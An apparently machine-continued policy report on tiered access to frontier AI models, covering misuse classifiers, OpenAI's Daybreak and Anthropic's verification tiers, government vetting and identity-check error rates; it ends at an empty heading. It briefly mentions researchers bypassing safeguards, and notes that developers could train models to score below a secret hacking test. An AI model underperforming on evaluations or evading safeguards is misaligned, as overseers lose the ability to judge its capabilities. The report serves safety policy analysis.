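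Anthropic tightened its computer security filters before loosening them. After Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. It loosened the filters with Fable 5.1 and told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session. The drop is partly due to a change of policy rather than better accuracy, since Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software flaws. Requests for penetration testing and exploit writing still go to an Opus model.

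Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, comparing their scores gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, Anthropic reports 60.9 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8 percent for Fable 5.1. When Fable's cybersecurity safeguards intervened, Opus 4.8 completed the task, which probably lowered Fable's score. The gap is about 8 percent of Mythos's score. Some of it may be due to chance, and it would be smaller on work that rarely involves security.

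If the biology classifier blocks a request before Fable 5 has written anything, Anthropic still charges for the request, even when the block is a mistake. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Anthropic doesn't charge for early blocks in computer security, where mistakes are more common.

### Separate models for specialists

Like Anthropic, OpenAI adjusts the safeguards on its general models by tier, but it also offers separate models for security work. Daybreak has two tiers that require approval, Blue and the more permissive Red. The table shows how OpenAI treats some of its models under each tier.

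| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

A Blue user who moves from GPT-6 Sol to the newer GPT-6.2 Sol loses the reduced refusals. Restricting a stronger model more tightly is sensible, but it means an access tier doesn't guarantee a fixed set of capabilities. A defender may have to qualify for a higher tier to keep doing the same work with the latest model.

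A separate model can in principle be safer than a filter. Wybitul points out that an attacker can't extract dangerous knowledge the public model never had. But a provider with many sensitive subjects might have to train and maintain dozens of versions.

OpenAI's Cyber models don't offer that kind of safety, because the general models can evidently do security work too. Otherwise there would be little point in giving Red users fewer refusals on them. OpenAI therefore still needs filters on its general models. A separate model does let the company set stricter conditions for its users. An organization approved for GPT-6 Cyber can start only after OpenAI has verified its security setup, and its requests must come from approved network addresses. OpenAI's guide to the program doesn't explain how the company trained the Cyber models, so it isn't clear how much they differ from the general ones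 in skill and how much only in which requests they refuse.

### Restrictions inside the model

To keep answers fast, providers often use classifiers that are less capable than the model they guard, and Wybitul notes that attackers can exploit this gap to avoid detection. A restriction built into the model itself wouldn't have this weakness. Wybitul discusses two ways to build in such a restriction but reports no experiments on either.

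A provider could train the model to answer differently depending on the user's authorization. Each question would appear in training both with and without a marker of permission, and the model would be rewarded for answering only if the marker was present. Current models are already more likely to help if a request looks legitimate, but users supply that context themselves and can invent it. The provider's servers would therefore have to add the marker in a form that users couldn't type.

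Wybitul thinks this could work in theory but would be more opaque and less modular than an external filter. That seems right. To move gene editing from one tier to another, a company could revise a classifier's rules in weeks, but it might have to retrain the main model to change a learned response. Training also gives the model a strong tendency to refuse but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Wybitul proposes confining dangerous knowledge to parts of the network that the provider can control separately, by combining two existing methods, UNDO and gradient routing. The provider would first use UNDO to remove knowledge of, say, virology from a model. It would then train a new model to imitate the stripped one, with a small added module for each sensitive subject. Gradient routing would ensure that virology examples changed only the virology module, by blocking the adjustments they would otherwise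 make to the rest of the network.

When someone asked about a virus, the model would activate the virology module. Software outside the model would detect this, check whether the user was authorized, and stop the answer if not. An attacker who kept the module inactive would gain nothing, because the model couldn't use the knowledge in it. Wybitul expects little delay because the modules would be small.

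The design depends on cleanly separating virology from the rest of the model's knowledge. Wybitul acknowledges that many methods for removing knowledge only hide it, and that harmless work may require some dangerous knowledge.

Another difficulty is that a model may be able to work out answers it never learned, so confining its learned knowledge to a module may not be enough. In a test involving Mythos 5, Anthropic examined whether models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models did better than specialized protein models by biological reasoning alone, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task.

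Until experiments show otherwise, classifiers adjusted by tier look like the most practical of these designs. They leave the dangerous capability in the model, where a jailbreak can reach it. But the provider can correct a classifier within weeks, as Anthropic did in August, and exempt one group of users from it without changing the model for everyone else.

### Why Anthropic paused new releases

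On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches. He explained that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The same day, Amodei announced a separate delay in training Anthropic's next model, from November until at least January, to improve the model's alignment and make its files harder to steal.

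A stronger model needs a better filter. Suppose, in the numerical example, that each harmful answer from a new model could do five times as much damage. To keep the total risk the same, the provider would have to miss only 2 in 100 harmful requests instead of 10. The invented classifier would then block 5,000 honest requests instead of 1,000. A more accurate classifier could be just as safe while blocking fewer honest requests.

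In June Anthropic chose the wide margin and released Fable 5 without waiting for a better filter. Amodei doesn't explain in this passage why the company didn't take the same approach again. One plausible reason is that a wider margin stops only requests that look at least slightly suspicious, so it does little against someone who can make a dangerous request look entirely harmless.

The pause has no fixed end date and appeared to still be in force in early December. Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's other released models remain available. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company is moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. That should help, but the passage on the pause doesn't specify an error rate or test that the classifiers must meet, so outsiders have no clear way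 to judge whether Anthropic resumes too soon.

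## Who is admitted to the higher tiers, and who decides

Looser safeguards for vetted users are safe only if the vetting keeps most attackers out. In computer security, the two main schemes are OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI introduced Daybreak's two higher tiers, Blue and Red, in August 2026. On October 6 Anthropic replaced its single level of reduced safeguards with three. The table summarizes both companies' rules for applicants.

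| Tier | Who may apply | Main evidence | Permitted work | User limit | Target review time | Still banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI standard | No application needed | None | Secure coding, code review, patching | Not applicable | Not applicable | Any cyber abuse |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies, governments | Identity, organization, intended work | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws and patches | None stated | None stated | Unauthorized testing, resale, use in products for customers |
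| Daybreak Red | Businesses and other enterprises | As for Blue | Advanced security tests, research into software flaws | None stated | None stated | As for Blue |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Identity or business check, description of the work | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws | No default limit | Two days | Extortion, knocking services offline, physical damage, mass destruction of data, election interference |
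| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations | Proof of testing work, such as accreditation, certificates or past reports | Penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer | As for Defense Access |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations | Authority to test critical systems, and a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet | Simulated attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers | 25 | None | As for Defense Access |

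In both programs, approval covers only an organization's own security work. A firm that wants to use Claude with reduced safeguards for clients needs a second approval from Anthropic, which takes about a week. The clients may then receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, but they can't prompt the model themselves.

OpenAI publishes less about how it chooses applicants. It considers their identity, the risks, the intended use, and how much they could strengthen computer security in general. The last factor would favor someone who maintains a widely used program over an equally trustworthy person who protects one small office.

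### Credentials instead of a learner stage

A penetration testing firm can apply for Red Team Access with any one of several proofs in its own name, including an accreditation such as CREST or the British government's CHECK scheme, or recent public credit for reporting a software flaw. A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. A company's in-house team has to prove that the company runs a serious security program and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Applicants who meet these conditions may still be rejected.

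Some of this evidence shows conduct as well as skill. A person who reported a flaw to the software's maker could have exploited or sold it and chose not to. A client reference shows that a firm was allowed to break into someone's systems and did the job acceptably. These are better signs of trustworthiness than an exam certificate, though a well-funded attacker could easily report one flaw to appear trustworthy.

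Neither program has an equivalent of supervised driving. A firm can apply for Red Team Access without ever having used Defense Access. If it qualifies only for the lower tier at first, it gets that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application. Anthropic's list of evidence doesn't include a clean record on a lower tier, though applicants for Specialized Access do have to show that they need it by explaining what they can't do under Red Team Access.

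A learner stage wouldn't stop a patient attacker, but it might prevent accidents, such as running an exploit against the wrong server, and it would give people without credentials a way to gain access. For now, supervision is up to employers. An approved organization can give access to members of the team it named in its application. A trainee at a testing firm can therefore use Red Team Access, but a skilled researcher who works alone can't apply for it.

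The programs mostly vet organizations, so many people get access with little or no individual scrutiny from the AI company. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user, including any who do no security work. The caps on the upper tiers limit how many people one mistaken approval can let in. For organizations that use Claude through Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts toward the cap, and an organization that exceeds it loses its special access everywhere until it removes someone.

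### Permission that depends on the model

Daybreak Blue users keep the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2. On GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, they get fewer refusals only if they work in an organization that also has Red approval. Two researchers with the same Blue approval can therefore get different answers to the same question from one of these three models if only one of them works for an organization with Red approval. The other can't apply for Red as an individual, although OpenAI acknowledges that some individuals have it as an exception.

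OpenAI delayed Astra in August after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Restricting a new model to organizations with Red approval gives OpenAI time to learn how people might misuse it, but defenders who work alone have to use an older model while attackers may have a newer one.

Anthropic instead varies the work each tier permits. All three of its tiers include Mythos 5.2, its newest restricted model, but only the upper two allow users to develop exploits. This gives small defenders access to the strongest model. The approach depends on classifiers that distinguish checking a flaw from exploiting it, which is difficult because a common way to check a flaw is to try to exploit it. Anthropic warns approved users to expect some mistaken blocks.

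### Access for biologists

Approval for security work does not lift Anthropic's biology safeguards, which stay on in every tier. According to Liu, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, the company announced a separate Life Sciences Verification Program alongside Mythos 5.1. The program is for vetted individuals and organizations whose work is affected by the biology restrictions.

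Vetting biologists is harder than vetting penetration testers. A tester can show permission from the system's owner, who has every reason to complain if the permission is false. A virus has no comparable owner who could give a biologist permission to study it. A university or funder can vouch for a project, but not for everything a scientist might ask about outside that project.

### The MAIAM proposal

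OpenAI and Anthropic assign tiers to users, whereas Toh and Jain would assign them to AI systems and have public bodies set the conditions for using each one. Tier 1, for learning, would consist of deliberately limited models that anyone could use anonymously or download. Tier 2, for research and development, would require registration and identity checks that get stricter as capability rises. Tier 3 would cover models at or near the frontier, open only to vetted organizations for approved purposes.

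A system's tier depends on four factors: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. Each factor points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one counts:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety)

Suppose a company offers a tutoring program that can also act online for days without supervision. Its purpose would put it in Tier 1, but its autonomy would put it in Tier 3, and the higher tier applies. This rule stops developers from avoiding scrutiny by calling a powerful agent a teaching aid. But because one high score outweighs three low ones, the rule could also restrict some fairly harmless systems.

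Applied to today's models, MAIAM would be much stricter than either company. Ordinary customers can use Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, with filters on dangerous subjects, but Tier 3 would apparently restrict both models to vetted organizations, even for routine tasks like drafting emails. MAIAM is also vague about how to choose among applicants. It uses the same four factors to cap how widely a system may be available, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download). Because none of these factors describes the user, a regulator would still need entry rules like those of Daybreak or the Cyber Verification Program.

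The proposal is more useful on who should decide. Toh and Jain argue that when developers classify their own systems, nobody independent verifies the result, and that thresholds set in law are imprecise and slow to change. They would have an independent evaluator, such as a national AI safety institute, classify the systems instead. They acknowledge that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that their scheme reduces this concentration but doesn't remove it.

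### How the US government became involved

The US government has gained influence over who is admitted without an independent evaluator. By early May the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organizations access to its Mythos model, according to Claims Journal (2026). On June 2 President Trump signed an order on the subject, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

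Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models," using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and can work with the government to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly gives officials no authority to create a mandatory license. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to advanced models where appropriate.

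Ten days later, the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 26, at the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers instead of opening it to everyone as planned. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes these customers as approved by the administration. OpenAI said their participation "has been shared with the government," as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That wording leaves unclear whether officials could veto customers or were only told whom OpenAI had chosen.

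In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a copy of the story on ChinaTechNews. A White House official replied that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases, which doesn't quite address the claim about who gets access.

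Whatever the legal form, the administration probably had an effective veto over GPT-5.6. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and it opened the model to the public only after the administration gave what Axios called a green light on July 8. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the arrangement licensing in all but name, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls it "de facto involuntary licensing."

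### The trusted partner list

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration finalized its framework for reviewing new models in August but had not published it by October 13. Sources described parts of it to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the government's 30-day review, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Open-weight models are exempt, so attackers could use those instead.

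The sources couldn't say who would count as a trusted partner. Just Security notes that the order doesn't define the term or specify how long the partners' early access lasts. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that a place on the list may still be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America."

Developers could train their models to score below the hacking test's threshold if they knew what the test contained, which is a good reason to keep it secret. Secret admission rules are much harder to justify, because applicants don't become more dangerous by learning that they need background checks. Anthropic publishes such requirements for Red Team Access.

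Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secret rules also help the companies that have seen them, and reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out when it previewed its framework. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework.

Other critics object to the amount of discretion. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained of "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out," according to AsiaOne. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based," according to PYMNTS. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. The order's only criteria for choosing partners are promoting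 secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. Like most executive orders, it creates no enforceable rights, so a company left off the list couldn't use it to challenge the decision in court.

Anthropic now also reviews every application for Specialized Access, its top tier, "in collaboration with the US government," but mentions no such role for the two lower tiers. Officials may know things about an applicant that a company can't find out, such as links to a foreign intelligence service. Members of Project Glasswing, the group to which Anthropic first offered Mythos in April, had an easier route to the top tier. They are moving to Specialized Access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic chose the first members months before it published the present criteria.

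### Picking winners in security

Selective access gives AI companies power over the security industry even when the government isn't involved. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. By early June, the company had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments. Axios observes that selective access lets AI companies make money from hacking tools while keeping the tools from criminals.

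Anthropic also competes with some of the firms it vets. It sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and suggests patches. A rival can apply to build a defensive product on Claude, but Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. This rule has a sound safety reason, because a customer who can prompt the model could ask for an exploit. Claude Security has a similar limit, since customers see the findings of its Mythos scans but can't access the model directly. Still, Anthropic decides which Claude-based products its competitors may sell, and without published reasons outsiders can't tell whether it turned a product down for safety or for profit.

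The companies reply that early access gives defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the company's restricted release gave defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became widely available or reached attackers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* makes much the same case for giving trusted defenders access to strong models.

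This is a good argument where many people use the same software. If a large company finds and fixes a flaw in a common operating system, a small clinic that installs the update is safer too. The argument is less convincing as a defense of giving some security vendors a head start over their competitors. A head start on one model is temporary, but AI companies keep releasing new models. If a new model comes out every four months and wider access follows four months after each release, the favored group will always be one model ahead.

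Anthropic also tries to extend the benefits of Mythos to people who don't have access to the model. It argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users steer a model directly, and that giving them only a patch or a security alert is much safer. The company is working with security vendors to build Mythos into tools that limit users in this way. It has also set aside $35 million in Claude credits for organizations that help secure open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Patches and alerts are more useful to people who want a flaw fixed than to those whose job is to simulate attacks.

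### Small teams and foreign defenders

Individuals can get only the lowest tier of reduced safeguards in each program. Even that tier is an improvement for many of them, since Axios reports that frontier models had often refused defenders' requests. Defense Access lets a bug hunter analyze malware and check a suspected flaw, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.

Red Team Access is harder for small testing firms to get. Applicants must confirm that they run background checks, use company-controlled devices and restrict outgoing network traffic, among other security measures. A bank probably does all of this already, but a firm with three employees may have to start from nothing. These measures matter because someone who breaks into an approved firm's account gets its permissions. Reviews are also taking longer than the two-week target, and a firm may lose work to an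 already approved competitor while it waits. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic doesn't describe any appeal to an outside body.

Access is less certain for foreign defenders. Anthropic's acceptance of British accreditation suggests that Red Team Access isn't limited to Americans. But a foreign power company seeking Specialized Access would presumably have to let US officials see which of its systems it wants to test, and some governments might not allow that. In June the Foundation for American Innovation understood that GPT-5.6 was available only to a small set of US companies. In August Axios' sources didn't know whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

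Even close US allies may have to wait to test new AI models. The White House wants new OpenAI and Anthropic models to go through US review before the UK's AI Security Institute tests them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes how access to frontier models is becoming a question of national security instead of open politics.

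Excluding foreign defenders could increase harm. Patches for shared software protect users everywhere, but nobody in the US is likely to look for flaws in a system that only one country's hospitals use. Attackers can also turn to other tools. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert, reviewed an analysis of the research that preceded the export controls on Fable 5. He found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). If he is right, the export controls denied foreign defenders a tool but did little to limit attackers.

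### Measuring the effect on harm

Anthropic based its case for widening access in August on reasoning rather than measured results. Its announcement included no figures for attacks prevented or for how much sooner defenders fixed flaws. The two companies' guides for applicants also don't include the number of people approved, rejected or later caught misusing their access. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the vetting is too strict or too lax.

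Anthropic could use the queue for Red Team Access to measure how much access helps defenders. It could review equally qualified applications in random order, then compare how many serious flaws the approved firms and the waiting firms find over the same few months. This would be close to a randomized trial, and it would add little burden for applicants, because many of them have to wait anyway. It would reveal much less about misuse, which is probably too rare among vetted firms to show up in a few months. Investigators may also never trace a successful attack back to the account used in it.

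## Checking who the user is

An identity check links an account to a real person or a registered business. Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona, a company that specializes in these checks, to verify individuals. OpenAI verifies people who apply for Daybreak on their own behalf. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks some users for identification when they try to use certain capabilities, and others during routine integrity checks. People who never applied for a higher tier may also have to show a passport.

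### From passport to security key

The applicant first photographs a government document, such as a passport or driving license, and software examines the image for signs of forgery. Anthropic accepts only the physical original and refuses scans, student cards, temporary paper IDs and mobile driving licenses. A document that passes is probably genuine, but the person holding it may have stolen it.

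The user then takes a live selfie. Liveness detection software estimates whether the camera is pointed at a living person or at a printout, a screen or a mask. Other software compares the face with the photo on the document. These two steps can catch a thief who uses someone else's passport, but they do little against a forger who puts his own photo on a fake one, because the faces match. An attacker can choose which step to beat, so a strong face check doesn't make up for a weak document check.

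Know-your-customer checks often search sanctions lists for the applicant's name. A clear result means only that the name isn't listed, and a common name can produce a false match. OpenAI's process includes know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI's support staff won't tell rejected applicants which checks led to the rejection.

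For a business, the equivalent is a search of a company registry, which shows that the company exists but not necessarily who controls it. To test this weakness for *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to firms in 182 countries that sell shell companies, to see whether they would ask for identity documents as international rules require. The results exposed poor oversight of shell companies, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Anthropic asks some small testing firms for a year-old registration, which slows down an attacker who has to form a new company but not one who can buy an old one.

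The last part of the process protects the approved account. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. During registration, the device creates a private key that never leaves it and a matching public key that OpenAI stores. At each login, the device uses the private key to sign a new random number from OpenAI, which checks the signature with the public key. Someone who steals the password can't log in without the device, and a fake login page can't get a signature that works on the real site because the device ties its signature to the real site's address.

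The device also supplies signed information about its model. This lets OpenAI reject passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager, which the user might be able to copy. Applicants have to set up the key before the identity check, and existing users had until October 1, 2026 to get one. Anyone who later removes the key can lose Daybreak approval and has to verify their identity again.

A login with the key shows that someone has the device, but not that they are the person who took the selfie. The owner can lend the key, and malware on the owner's computer can use the account after a genuine login. The requirement can also hurt honest users, who may permanently lose their accounts if they lose every login method and recovery key.

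### How often the checks are wrong

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few tests of the whole process. The US General Services Administration had 3,991 people photograph their own IDs and faces for five commercial products. One product rejected 10.5 percent of genuine users, three rejected between 14 and 16 percent, and one rejected 53.1 percent.

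Participants didn't learn whether they had passed, so they had no reason to retake a bad photo. Claude users get several attempts, which should lower the share who fail in the end. But the study left out people who gave up partway through, and they may have had the most trouble.

The study didn't report how much fraud the products caught. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested each step separately and measured both kinds of error. It gave seven document checkers real IDs from Maryland and California and fakes from its investigators' laboratory. Four rejected too many real documents to meet the department's threshold, and five accepted too many fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One product rejected more than 97 percent of the real documents and still accepted more than 10 percent of the fakes.

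Face matching did much better, with 10 of 16 products meeting all the thresholds (Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*). Results for liveness detection fell in between. Only one of 12 products that require no action from the user met the threshold for stopping attacks (Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*). The table shows some of the better results, including figures that the vendors Microblink and Paravision reported for their own products.

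| Product tested by DHS | Genuine users or documents rejected | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Document check, best overall (Microblink) | 3.15% | 0.88% |
| Document check, fewest false rejections | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Face match (Paravision) | Below 0.08% | Below 0.01% |
| Liveness, no action by the user (Paravision) | Below 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Liveness, with action by the user (Idemia) | 4.8% | 3.3% |

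If errors at each step were independent, combining Microblink's document check with Paravision's two face checks would reject about 4 percent of honest applicants. Many products would do much worse. Repeated attempts help forgers, since a fake with a 13.8 percent chance of passing each attempt has about a 36 percent chance of passing at least one of three independent attempts. Most vendors took part in these tests anonymously, so the results don't show how accurate Persona is.

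Error rates also differ between groups. One of the five products in the federal study rejected Black users and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average of 15.8 percent, and another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander users significantly less often. The best product showed no significant differences. In an earlier round of DHS tests, liveness checks that required the user to do something failed for 20 percent of people aged 46 or over and 9 percent of those aged 18 to 45, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

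NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, from the US government's standards institute, explains that false rejections, which lock out legitimate users, depend heavily on photo quality. Dim lighting, for instance, causes more of them for people with dark skin. False matches happen even with excellent photos, partly because developers trained an algorithm on too few faces from some groups. Verihubs, a vendor, cites a NIST report in which the same setting falsely matched Polish men aged 35 to 50 once in 25,000 comparisons and Nigerian women aged 65 and over about once in 35. Such errors make it easier for someone who resembles one of these women to use her stolen documents.

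### Screening 100,000 applicants

Even a fairly accurate check rejects far more honest people than malicious ones if malicious applicants are rare. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a higher tier and 100 of them are malicious. A check that rejects 80 percent of the malicious applicants and 2 percent of the honest ones would turn away 80 malicious people and 1,998 honest people.

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
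|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Rejected | 80 | 1,998 | 2,078 |
| Admitted | 20 | 97,902 | 97,922 |

Here the check cuts the malicious share from 1 in 1,000 applicants to about 1 in 4,900 admitted users. But 96 percent of the people it rejects are honest, so a rejection is very poor evidence that someone is dangerous. If only 1 applicant in 10,000 were malicious, the same check would reject about 250 honest people for each malicious one.

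The assumption about honest applicants is optimistic. If the check rejected them as often as the best product in the federal study did, it would turn away about 10,500 instead of 1,998.

At the lower rate, a second review of rejected applicants would be feasible, since one reviewer spending ten minutes on each of the 2,078 cases would need about nine weeks. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification, although some applicants can try again. OpenAI also removed access from some Daybreak Blue users after a technical problem in its verification process, then apologized and told them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval.

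### Identity and intent

The check may also stop fewer than the assumed 80 percent of malicious applicants. A passport doesn't show what someone plans to do, and a first-time offender has a clean record. Suppose 60 of the 100 malicious applicants use their own genuine documents and aren't on any list. Even a perfect identity check would then stop at most 40. To stop 80, the provider would need other evidence, such as a reference from a client or an employer's confirmation that the work is real.

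The check may still reduce misuse among people it can't screen out. They have to attach their real name to the account or commit another crime to get false papers, and some will decide not to apply. If half of the 100 never applied, the check in the example would admit 10 malicious users instead of 20. Deterrence is likely to work best on opportunists with something to lose, and worst on attackers who expect to be out of reach of the police.

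Besides leaving a trail for investigators, a verified name could help a provider keep out people it has banned, because a second passport in another name is harder to get than a new email address. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to collect the number on an identity document, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. A provider that kept these numbers could check each new applicant's number against those of people it had banned.

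### What banks have learned

Banking is the closest large test of identity checks. Besides verifying who their customers are, US banks have to report suspicious transactions and assess how likely each customer is to launder money.

LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, surveyed 1,181 compliance professionals and estimated that fighting financial crime costs $206.1 billion worldwide, according to Finextra's *Compliance costs for financial institutions reaches $206.1 billion*. *Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) estimates that anti-money-laundering rules affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and cost over a hundred times as much as the authorities recover. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind this estimate: authorities intercept about $3 billion of $3 trillion in criminal funds, while compliance costs more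 than $300 billion.

These figures are rough, and Pol calls the underlying data poorly validated. They also cover all the rules against money laundering, not just identity checks. More importantly, the amount of money authorities seize doesn't measure any crime prevented because criminals couldn't open accounts.

Even allowing for deterrence, there is little sign that anti-money laundering rules have succeeded. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) describes a paper by Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter, who call the system a failure. Reuter finds no evidence that money laundering has declined or become more difficult. He objects that official assessments measure the system's own output, such as the number of reports banks file, and that banks have an incentive to over-report. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international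 standards, has itself found that countries with strong compliance don't necessarily have less illegal activity.

Experiments also suggest that banks screen customers weakly. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up shell companies and asked all the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. Some companies looked innocuous, while others suggested corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion. The researchers found that banks responded only slightly to risks linked to an applicant's country.

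TD Bank had a compliance program that was adequate on paper, but it neglected to monitor what customers did after it accepted them. According to The Regulatory Review, the bank failed to monitor $18.3 trillion in transactions over ten years and helped criminals launder hundreds of millions of dollars. It pleaded guilty in October 2024 and faced more than $3 billion in penalties. An AI company could make the same mistake if it spent heavily on checking passports and little on detecting misuse by verified users.

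AI companies have one advantage over banks: they see what the user asked for. A bank sees a transfer, which may look the same whether or not the money is legitimate.

Banks' caution has also hurt honest customers. George Pavlidis, whose work The Regulatory Review summarizes, argues that overly rigid rules lead banks to drop higher-risk clients and put heavy burdens on nonprofits. AI companies have a similar incentive to be overcautious, because rejecting an honest applicant loses them at most a customer, while admitting an attacker could cause a public scandal. In April 2026 the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau proposed judging banks' programs by outcomes instead of procedures. Regulators expect that fewer low-risk customers would then lose access because of false alarms.

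### Faces, names and leaks

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* that the policy in force since July 8 covers facial geometry templates as well as ID scans and selfies. A template is a set of measurements that software uses to recognize a face, and some US states may treat it as legally protected biometric information. If a template leaks, the person can't change their face as they would a password.

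Anthropic says that Persona stores the images and that Anthropic doesn't copy them, although Anthropic staff can view verification records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic also says it doesn't use identity data to train its models. Persona may use the data to support verification and improve fraud prevention. A later version of Anthropic's page applies similar terms to "fraud prevention partners."

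Leaving the images with a specialist protects them from a break-in at Anthropic, but it also creates a single store of documents that could attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that a breach at a customer service contractor may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, who had submitted them in appeals about their age. The best protection is to delete images soon after a check. In the federal study, vendors had to delete participants' data within 24 hours. Anthropic tells users that it sets retention limits, but it doesn't say on its help page how long they are. The drawback of quick deletion is that investigators may later want the document.

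Verifying an account also ends the user's anonymity, and Anthropic will disclose verification data in response to valid legal demands. The usual reply is that people who want to stay anonymous can keep using the ordinary tier. That is reasonable for Daybreak, which people choose to join, but weaker for Claude, where users can face a routine check without ever asking for extra access.

Providers can reduce the privacy risk without giving up identity checks. Wybitul recommends analyzing use with privacy-preserving systems such as Anthropic's Clio. A provider could also store names separately from conversations and let staff connect the two only after evidence of serious misuse.

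### Russian passports and missing documents

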